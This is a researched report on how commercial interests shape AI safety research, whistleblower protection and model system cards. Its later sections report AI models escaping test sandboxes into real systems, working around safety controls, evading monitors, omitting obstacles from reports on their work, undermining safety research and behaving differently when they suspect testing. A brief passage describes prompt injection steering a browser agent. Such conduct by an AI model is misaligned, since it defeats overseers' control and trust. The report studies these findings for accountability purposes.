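Brundage also left because people often dismiss the industry's warnings about AI as hype, and he hoped they would take him more seriously as an outsider. OpenAI said it was excited to learn from his work and offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models. He hesitated to accept because the help might compromise his independence, or at least the appearance of it.

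OpenAI disbanded Brundage's team when he left. Its economists moved to Chatterji, so the group Cunningham complained about in 2025 had worked under Brundage a year earlier. Meyer suggests that losing parts of his job to newer executives may also have finally led Brundage to leave, though Brundage didn't say so.

Other safety staff were leaving as well. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of human-level AI remained. Kokotajlo was a critic of the company, and the numbers are his estimate. If his figures are roughly right, OpenAI would probably have published less safety research even if its reviewers had approved every paper.

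### The exit agreements

Kokotajlo had also refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Employees who left had to promise never to criticize the company, or they could lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned). He stood to lose nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

After Vox revealed the practice in May 2024, OpenAI dropped the condition and released most former employees from their promises. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision, and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Former employees couldn't have counted on that, though, and the threat was enough to keep people quiet. The practice went back to at least 2019, so for about five years outsiders couldn't tell whether former employees were silent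 because they were satisfied or because they had signed an agreement.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop banning criticism over risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because these mostly protect people who report crimes and other violations, and many of the dangers they feared were not yet illegal.

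Proving retaliation is also difficult. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that the firing was unrelated to her objections. She denies the allegation. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and a colleague with similar doubts about a product might well keep quiet.

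### What the law protects

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected some AI employees who report a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

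California's whistleblower protection for AI employees is narrow. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so a chatbot that contributed to 100 separate suicides would not qualify. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, which leaves out an engineer who discovers a danger by chance. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing who is eligible.

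The European Union protects more people. Its 2019 whistleblower directive covers employees, contractors and former staff who report breaches of certain EU laws, which have included the AI Act since August 2026. If a company dismisses someone who made a report, it must prove it had another reason, which would help in cases like that of the fired executive. Whistleblowers may go to the press if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent, and they can't sign these rights away in a contract. The report must concern a breach of the law, but neglecting a danger may itself be a breach, because the AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks from their most powerful models. A researcher employed in San Francisco would probably find it hard to rely on these protections.

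The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI companies. Congress has several proposals before it:

- Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, from May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law.
- In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Congress was still working on that bill in early December.
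- The Great American AI Act, a broader bipartisan draft, has whistleblower provisions of its own.
- A House bill from October 2026 would protect people who report wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026).

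Sayidali and colleagues prefer Grassley's standard to California's because it doesn't require a catastrophe. Their example is an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Under current law, it is unclear whether an employee who had warned the government beforehand would have had any protection. They add that the proposals don't address all the pressures that keep AI staff quiet.

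None of these laws or bills would clearly have helped Cunningham. Unemployment is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, and it would be hard to present as a specific danger to public safety under Grassley's bill. A company usually breaks no law by refusing to publish a sound paper. The House bill might protect an economist who reported that a company had deceived the public about its own findings. But it would not give the economist the right to publish the study, because the data would still belong to the company.

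## Which AI risks companies study and which they leave out

The disputes at Google and OpenAI concerned a few papers that outsiders mostly could not read, but anyone can count the papers AI companies publish and sort them by topic. If a company publishes many papers on some risks and almost none on others, commercial interests may have shaped its research even if nobody blocked a paper. The pattern may also have innocent causes, and counting papers is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

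### Counting the papers

The largest count is in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025). It compares five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and the University of Washington). It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, mostly from OpenAlex, a public database of research, with others from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. It excludes system cards.

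To find safety research, the researchers first kept only papers whose title or abstract contained a word such as "safety", "bias" or "evaluation", which removed about half. An OpenAI language model then rejected about two thirds of the remaining papers, leaving 1,178 on safety and reliability, and sorted these into eight categories. The researchers divided credit for each paper according to its authors' affiliations, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

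By this measure, companies devoted a larger share of their generative AI papers to safety than universities did (16% against 12%). Most of the companies' effort went into alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend) and testing. Work on both grew markedly from 2020–2022 to 2023–2025. Companies published little in either period about policy or how their products affect people after release, and their attention to bias declined. They also published very little on the safety of AI agents, which they were beginning to sell.

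Strauss and colleagues then searched all the generative AI papers, not just the safety ones, for words linked to particular risks. The last two columns below adjust for the universities having written more than twice as many papers.

| Topic | Company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5.2 | 14.8 |
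| Finance | 9 | 36 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 | 16 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Audits and disclosure | 7 | 15 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Accuracy | 24 | 28 | 15.7 | 7.8 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Companies wrote about medicine and misinformation less than half as often as universities did, but twice as often about accuracy, which includes hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Paying customers care a lot about accuracy, so this fits a commercial explanation.

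Companies covered the category of persuasion, flattery and addiction almost as often as universities did, though one would expect them to avoid it more than any other. But the numbers are tiny, and none of the 22 papers dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with chatbots.

Keyword searches also miss relevant papers. The medical search used the terms "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it could overlook a paper on chatbots that give patients advice at home. The database also seems to have lacked the final version of one of OpenAI's best-known alignment papers, which has 13,000 citations.

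### What the 4% means

The study found that only 4% of company papers (67 of 1,527) dealt with these high-risk areas, compared with 6% of university papers. The researchers' own summary, the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), wrongly states that the other 96% of corporate "safety" outputs stop at concerns that arise before release. The 1,527 papers cover generative AI of every kind, so that 96% includes papers on making models faster or cheaper.

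Strauss and colleagues report what percentage of the papers on each topic counted as safety research, for example 38% for misinformation and 55% for accuracy. If these percentages were the same for companies and universities, about 32 of the 255 company safety papers (12%) covered a high-risk area, compared with about 82 of the 438 university ones (19%). By this rough estimate, companies are still behind universities, but they devoted about one in eight of their safety papers to these risks, not one in twenty-five.

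Universities also neglect much of this research. Strauss and colleagues, with help from two AI models, estimated that only 15% to 35% of the papers on testing dealt substantively with models in real use. The share was similar for companies and universities.

### What developers report about social impacts

Companies can discuss risks outside research papers, including in the reports they issue when they release a model. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 of these reports from developers, along with 183 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored the reports on seven topics, giving 0 for not covering a topic, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for results a reader could properly understand.

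Developers' evaluations of their own models scored 0.72 on average, and outside evaluations scored 2.62. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for work on these topics. A study of bias will have something to report about bias, whereas a release report got a zero for every topic it skipped. A high score also doesn't mean that an evaluation was good, because the scores measure how much detail a report gives.

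The comparison between types of developer is more informative, because it uses release reports for all of them:

| Topic | Companies | Nonprofits | Universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent, sexual or otherwise sensitive content | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Worse performance for some groups | 0.68 | 0.25 | 1.62 |
| Environmental cost | 0.57 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
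| Financial cost | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Labor of data workers and moderators | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.77 |

Nonprofits have no shareholders, yet their average was almost the same as the companies'. Companies reported more about bias than nonprofits or universities did. All three groups neglected the people who label data and screen disturbing content, often for low pay. Because nonprofits and universities share this gap, the profit motive can't be its main cause.

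Environmental impact is the exception, and companies scored less than half as much as other developers for reporting it. The average score across all developers fell from about 1.6 for the 17 models released in 2022 to about 0.2 for the 47 released in the first nine months of 2025. Developers had already shown that they could estimate these impacts, so difficulty can't explain why they stopped reporting them.

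Meta still got full marks on environmental cost for Llama 4 in April 2025, while Google's scores fell to zero for its recent Gemini models. Meta's score for bias, however, had fallen from 3 for the first two Llama models to 1 for Llama 4.

### What the developers said

In September 2025 Reuel and colleagues also interviewed people who worked for model developers, promising them anonymity. One said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said that, given the political climate, bias was "something we downplay". Another said that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything" about the environment.

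These remarks are better evidence of a commercial motive than any count of papers, because the speakers had no obvious reason to make their own industry look worse than it is. But there were only a few interviews, so they can't show how common the attitude is.

The interviewees also gave more innocent reasons. Good tests for most social impacts don't exist, and designing them takes a lot of time. One nonprofit struggled to estimate its emissions because some cloud providers won't reveal where their data centers are. Sensitive content gets the most attention partly because it is easier to define and measure, and partly because business customers worry that an obscene chatbot would embarrass them.

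### The areas that looked neglected in 2024

In an earlier study, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, and tried to predict the gaps from companies' incentives. The three worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and wanted to help funders avoid paying for work that companies would do anyway.

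They found that 39% of the papers were about improving the human feedback used to train models, and 24% were about interpretability. Only two papers were about building AI that is safe by design, and only one was about model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study the misbehavior. None was mainly about the risks of AI systems interacting with one another.

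Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting these three areas because they had little to gain from them. Model organisms looked especially unattractive because showing that a model can learn to deceive people might alarm the public, encourage regulation, and help a plaintiff prove that the company knew of the danger. Meta had the same reasons not to study harm to teenagers.

The count was rough because Delaney and colleagues included only papers that the companies' websites linked to or that had certain keywords in their titles. In a comment under Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a blog post about the findings, Arthur Conmy estimated that the search had missed about half of DeepMind's interpretability work. The count covered only 80 papers, so a handful of missing ones could double the share of a small category.

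The prediction about model organisms has not held up well. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to find it, and three did. OpenAI reported the same year that training a model to give wrong answers in one narrow area could make it misbehave in others. These examples don't establish what share of company research now covers the topic, but they show that companies did not avoid it.

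There is less to report on interacting AI systems. Strauss and colleagues still found agent safety notably absent from company research in early 2025, but in June 2026 DeepMind and its partners offered outside researchers $10 million to study interacting systems.

The prediction may have failed because Delaney and colleagues deliberately left out the values of the companies' leaders and staff. All three companies had founders who worried about large-scale dangers from AI, and people with that worry would want to know whether a model can learn to deceive, even if the answer is bad for business.

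### Does a skewed portfolio show bias?

Whether a company's research is skewed depends on what an unbiased company would study, and an unbiased company would not study every risk equally. Suppose that in a year a company team can finish six papers on alignment or two on misinformation, while a university team can finish two on alignment or three on misinformation. Together they will finish the most papers if the company studies only alignment and the university studies only misinformation. Someone counting the papers would then find that the company had no papers on misinformation, even though it had nothing to hide.

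This is why a skew in topics is weak evidence of bias, as it was for the social media researchers with ties to companies. Better evidence would come from observations that one explanation predicts and the others don't:

| Possible reason for the skew | Observation that would favor it |
|---|---|
| Commercial interest | A company stops reporting a harm that it knows how to measure, or reports it only when the law requires |
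| Expertise | The gap shrinks when university computer scientists are the only comparison |
| Access to data | Each group publishes most on the topics where it has the best data |
| Difficulty of measurement | Universities and nonprofits neglect the same topics |
| Beliefs about the gravest risks | Researchers keep the same priorities after they leave for a nonprofit |
| Unpublished work | The company's files contain studies of the missing topics |

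Expertise probably explains much of the gap in medicine, since several of the universities have medical schools and hospitals. It is a weaker explanation for the gap in misinformation, because two of the five companies, Meta and Google, have dealt with misinformation on their platforms for years.

Universities publish little about how people use chatbots because they lack access to the data. Companies have records of billions of conversations, so we would expect them to lead the research on harm after release, but Strauss and colleagues found that they don't. Privacy concerns may hold some companies back, and so may the fear that a published study will be used against them in a lawsuit.

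Some of the missing research has been done but not published. In spring 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users excessively, and then withdrew it. The company admitted that it had been researching emotional reliance but had not included this work in its pre-release checks. The AI Disclosures Project blames competition for the rushed release, but also quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who considers it an honest technical mistake. A count of published papers would have missed both the research and the failure to use it.

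The best explanation for the neglect of slow harms to the mind is that they are hard to measure. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the technical documents of seven leading model developers and found that the documents underplayed addiction and deskilling, the loss of skills that people hand over to AI. They then searched about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025. Only 10 dealt with harm to users' thinking or mental health, and of those, two covered addiction and none covered deskilling. Psychologists may be publishing such work elsewhere, but AI researchers at universities are evidently ignoring these harms too.

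Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that companies ignore these harms because there is no money in persuading people to use a product less. They also mention that such harms are hard to detect early and that researchers prefer problems on which they can make quick progress. Finally, they suggest that academics follow the industry's lead. If so, companies would be partly responsible for universities' neglect of these harms, and universities would be a poor baseline for comparison. Comparing academics who take industry money with those who don't would help settle this. Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that their list is based largely on their own perception.

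Sincere belief also affects which risks companies study. The peer-reviewed version of Strauss and colleagues' *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (2026) attributes companies' priorities both to business and to a philosophy that puts possible future catastrophes ahead of present harms. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone has good reason to study that risk before biased hiring software. Critics may think this belief is mistaken, but that would not make it a conflict of interest. The two can still be hard to tell apart, because people find it easier to believe things that suit their employer.

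Many companies that don't develop AI are also silent about its risks. *Unmitigated?* (2026) estimates that 62% of the world's 1,000 largest companies publicly acknowledge no AI risks. The developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged the most risks.

The evidence for a commercial motive is strong for environmental harm, which companies report much less than others do, and staff admit why. It is moderate for bias, which one employee described downplaying, though companies still report on it more than nonprofits do. For misinformation, the motive is plausible but unproven. The whole field neglects addiction, so it is hard to single out companies.

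### When safety research improves the product

Alignment is the safety topic that companies study most, and also the one that helps them most. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training then makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Researchers first developed the method for safety, but it also turned models that only continued a text into assistants that do what users ask, so companies would have had good reason to work on it even if they cared nothing about safety.

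This overlap can benefit safety, because a company will spend far more on a method that also earns money. So alignment research isn't less sound or useful just because the company profits from it.

Companies may neglect alignment research that isn't profitable. Delaney and colleagues expected them to prefer methods that improve current models over more speculative ones, such as having two AI systems debate while a person judges. People may need the speculative methods once AI systems do work that nobody can easily check.

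Training a model on people's preferences can make it more pleasing to customers, but it can also teach the model to flatter, because people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. Anthropic researchers published this finding in 2023, even though it exposed a weakness in a method the company's own products relied on.

Some critics see research on future catastrophes as a distraction from harms that AI already causes. Tobacco companies funded distracting research on other companies' products, such as asbestos, whereas an AI company's alignment research describes dangers of its own technology. Such research could still have a similar effect if it left fewer researchers and journalists to examine current harms.

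### How industry money affects the rest of the field

Companies can also influence what others study by funding their research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences and used their acknowledgments to identify who funded them. The share with industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

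Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. Industry funded about 10% of all the papers, other funders supported 51%, and the remaining 39% had no funding. By these figures, about 30% of the highly cited papers were industry-funded. Industry-funded papers also cited one another slightly more than expected and cited older work less.

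Strauss and colleagues found a similar advantage for papers by company staff, which averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers. Even after adjusting for topic, company papers had about four and a half times the odds of being among the most-cited 1%.

Neither study shows that company money itself leads to more citations. Companies can afford experiments that universities can't, they hire and fund people who were already successful, other researchers need to cite the company models they use, and some of the work is better.

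Citations influence which topics young researchers choose and who gets jobs and grants. Industry money can therefore shift a field's attention without changing anyone's opinion, much as it did in Holman and Bruner's model, where newcomers copied the most productive scientists. It would be a problem for safety if studying topics that companies avoid began to hurt academic careers.

Public and charitable funders can pay for the research that companies neglect, as Delaney and colleagues intended. To study harms that appear only when AI systems are in use, outside researchers also need usage data. Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved academics samples of privacy-protected usage records, accredited auditors deeper access under confidentiality agreements, and regulators the power to demand the rest. They also propose some legal protection for companies that share data.

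## Safety reports issued with new AI models

Research papers mostly deal with AI models in general. Anyone who wants to know whether a particular new model could help someone build a weapon has to read its system card, and the company that sells the model also writes the card. The longest cards are more than 200 pages.

### How a company produces a system card

A company releasing a new AI model chooses which dangers to look for and which tests to use. It then runs most of the tests itself, as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). They are the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while only vetted users can use Mythos. Anthropic also tests a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, which gives a better idea of what someone who got past the safeguards could do.

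The company also sets, and can change, the thresholds of ability or risk at which it promises to take more precautions. In August 2026 Anthropic updated its thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). Revising a threshold may be good science, since a first attempt is bound to be crude, but when a company revises one, it may already know roughly how its next model will score.

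The company that develops a model writes the conclusion of its safety report and decides when to publish the report. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 as an "experimental" model and published a short model card about three weeks later. People who used the model in the meantime had no report on its risks. A card can also leave out part of a product line. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro.

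Companies sometimes revise a system card after publishing it. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Six days later it expanded the card's stated limitations, adding that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", according to the change log of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI deserves credit for the addition and for keeping a public log, but people who read the card at launch would have missed the warning.

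### From a test result to "low risk"

Several cards from late 2026 cover the danger that AI will automate AI research, so that models improve faster than people can check them.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for rating this risk as low for Mythos 5.1: the model was "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers", and its effect on the pace of research was "in line with current trends". The second reason is weaker than it sounds because, if the trend is upward, a model that keeps up with it is more capable than the last one, and a steady trend can still lead to a dangerous outcome.

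Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 was more precise, reporting no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development". Giving a number is an improvement because outsiders can dispute it.

In November Anthropic decided that its next model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected, citing an outside estimate that AI was already speeding up research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times. That estimate is too uncertain for Anthropic to prove that the speedup is below 2, or for critics to prove that it is above 2. Whether the model crossed a threshold set at a doubling therefore depends on who has the burden of proof, and Anthropic decides who does.

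That month, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the first model it had released that did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, praised the company for admitting this. OpenAI's "High" is compatible with Anthropic's "low" because OpenAI was rating what the model can do, while Anthropic was rating the risk, which also depends on safeguards. A reader who compared only the two words could wrongly conclude that OpenAI's model was far more dangerous.

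In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI from "very low" to "low" after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The change was honest, but "low" has no number attached, so readers can't tell whether the estimated risk doubled or grew a hundredfold.

Companies sometimes explain why a result that reaches a threshold shouldn't count. Anthropic tested whether a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 could run a covert influence campaign, and the score fell within the range Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models and the targets were simulated people. Both are real weaknesses, but Anthropic knew before running the test that the targets were simulated, so it could have said in advance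 how much a high score would count. Without such a statement, readers can't tell whether it would have been as skeptical of a low score.

### One try or ten

A model that succeeds at a dangerous task on 10% of single tries will succeed at least once in ten independent tries about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). A company could truthfully report either figure, but reporting 10% makes the model look much safer.

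The calculation fails if the tries are not independent. An average of 10% could also mean that the model always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, in which case the figure stays at 10% however many tries it gets. Readers can't tell which is true unless the company reports how the model did on repeated tries at the same task.

Which measure is better depends on the danger. A hacker can often try an attack ten times and see at once which attempt worked, so the 65% success rate over ten attempts is more informative. Someone who asks for a way to make a poison may be unable to tell one good answer from nine bad ones, so the 10% rate for a single attempt is closer to the real danger.

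Repeated attempts also make a safeguard more likely to fail at least once. If a model refuses 99% of attempts to misuse it, and the attempts are independent, there is about a 63% chance that at least one in 100 will succeed. Small percentages can mislead in another way when a model is heavily used. During internal use, Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. That rate is reassuringly low, but it could still mean hundreds of cases in 10 million responses.

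The format of a test can matter as much as the number of tries. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's card for its o3 model. OpenAI used a test of how well a model can solve problems in virology experiments, and asked for the single correct answer to each question. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%, so o3 looked no more dangerous. SecureBio, which designed the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

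The easier version failed to show an improvement that was real, and readers of the card had no way to know this. This isn't evidence that OpenAI chose the easier version to hide the improvement, because SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method.

In November 2026, Anthropic reported biology results that could support two different headlines. Teams used Mythos 5.2 on a hard problem involving viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for helping to create new weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that the company had not made clear what result would have crossed it.

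### When testers don't try hard enough

Testers can also make a dangerous ability look absent by eliciting it poorly. Suppose a task has five steps and the model must get all of them right. With a basic prompt, it gets each step right 60% of the time, so it completes the task about 8% of the time (0.6^5). With better tools and instructions, it gets each step right 90% of the time and completes the task about 59% of the time (0.9^5). If the company's threshold is 50%, testers who use the basic prompt will report that the model is safely below it, while testers who use the better tools and instructions will report that the model has crossed it.

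Weak elicitation usually makes a model look less capable, and therefore less dangerous, so the errors don't cancel out. OpenAI acknowledged in its o3 system card that such evaluations "represent a lower bound for potential capabilities". A failed test is therefore weaker evidence of what a model can do than a passed one, especially if a determined criminal would spend longer on the problem than the testers did.

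A company has a commercial reason to elicit some of a model's abilities better than others, because high scores in coding help to sell the model while high scores in virology bring restrictions. Readers could check for this if companies reported the prompts, tools and number of tries used in both kinds of test. Reed and colleagues found that none of the three reports they studied described elicitation in full. The companies may withhold these details for fear of helping attackers or giving away valuable techniques. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies show the details to an independent body, which could publicly confirm that the testers had followed good practice.

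A test can also give misleading results if the model suspects it is being tested and behaves better than it otherwise would. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic found signs that this suspicion had influenced the model's behavior in 43% of Mythos 5.2's behavioral tests, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. But according to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the behavior changed.

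The correction could be modest. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tests overall, but never when it suspects it is being tested. If it suspects this in 43% of tests, all the misbehavior occurs in the other 57%, where the rate is about 1.8% (1% ÷ 0.57). The correction could be much larger if the model is most suspicious in the tests of the worst behavior.

### What the reports leave out

The most detailed check of what companies report uses STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Researchers developed it with advice from experts in government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. It has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. They cover six areas:

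- why the test is relevant to a real threat
- how the testers built and graded it
- how they elicited the model's abilities
- how the model scored, and how uncertain the score is
- how people did on the same test
- how the company got from the results to its conclusion

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. Two of the three researchers usually scored each test separately, then settled disagreements with the third. The researchers also invited the companies' safety teams to object.

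OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for another set of biology questions. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google at most 5 of 19. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met in at least one of the three companies' reports, so each company could improve by copying the others.

Google's report left out human experts' scores on the same tests. Readers could see that Gemini 2.5 Pro was better than earlier Gemini models, but not whether it was good enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores and found that the model beat them on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison is unfair to the experts because they took a harder version of the test. Even so, Google's report had presented a dangerous-looking result as routine progress.

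None of the companies met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question from its tests or said what evidence would have changed its conclusion. The second omission matters most for a conflict of interest. Anthropic did publish thresholds for individual tests, but a company that doesn't specify in advance how it will combine test results can always find a reason to give more weight to the reassuring ones. Reed and colleagues would let companies change their minds later, as long as readers could see that they had.

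These scores measure how much the companies reported, not how well they ran the tests. The sample is only three reports, all from before STREAM existed. Reed and colleagues have the impression that reporting is becoming more detailed.

Readers also need to know how the testers were connected to the company. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes reporting this in an audit card, which could be a separate document or a section of the system card. The card would list who the testers were, what they tested and how, how much access and time they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work.

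Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports by companies and outside testers from 2023 to 2025, giving each item 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a thorough account. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the testers evaluated, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for how the testers were chosen and paid. Only three of the 20 reports gave any information on that last item, so readers could learn almost nothing about the testers' interests.

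The AI Agent Index covers 30 leading agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as booking travel or writing code. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four had their own system card at the end of 2025. Developers disclosed no results from their own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no results from outside tests for 23.

The researchers found no public information for about 15% of all the items they looked up (198 of 1,350). Safety items were missing more often, at 43% for chat agents, 63% for business agents and 64% for agents that browse the web. Leon Staufer, who led both this study and the one on audit cards, calls the pattern a weak form of "safety washing".

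A more innocent explanation is that most of these agents run on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and their developers may think the model's own card is enough. It isn't, because an agent's tools and memory can create new dangers. A hidden instruction on a web page may make a chatbot write something silly, but it could make a browser agent with access to a bank account send someone money.

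### Bad news in the cards

Companies can fairly point out that their safety reports include many unfavorable findings. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its other recent models, and that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared in one set of tests. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than its predecessor to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and was better at evading monitors in some tests. The company has also announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in a model.

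Anthropic published a separate account of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems. The models had been told they were in simulated tests, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the incidents. After finding it, the company searched a broader set of about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

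In their safety reports, AI companies publish more about the faults of their own products than companies in most other industries do. Meta kept its Project Mercury research private until a lawsuit exposed it, and drug companies began to post their failed trials only under pressure from journals and the law. But outsiders don't have a full list of the tests AI companies run, so they can't tell from the reports how much was left out.

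A company can also report a bad result but play it down. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with earlier cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the card most clearly made the models look better than the evidence allowed when it presented safety results that had got worse. For example, an outside test had found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to undermine safety research. Anthropic reported such results, but beneath a reassuring headline.

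Drug companies used this kind of spin in articles about trials. But a sevenfold increase can also mislead without the underlying rates, since it could mean a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%. The criticism fits the Mythos 5.1 card less well, because its opening summary includes the finding that the model was less honest under pressure.

Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the best scores in the June card, because they depended on Anthropic's private test software, large amounts of computing power or settings that customers can't use. Fable 5's safeguards also complicated testing, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. When the model flagged a question as risky, it refused to answer or passed the question to an older model, and testers had to decide how to score those cases. Simula found similar limits on checking results across the industry. It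 judged Anthropic more open than OpenAI and Google about comparisons with competitors and about whether its models had seen test questions during training.

### The AI Safety Index

Rankings give companies a reason to disclose more. For the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies, and seven experts graded them in six areas. The scores below are averages of the experts' grades, on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

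| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D- |

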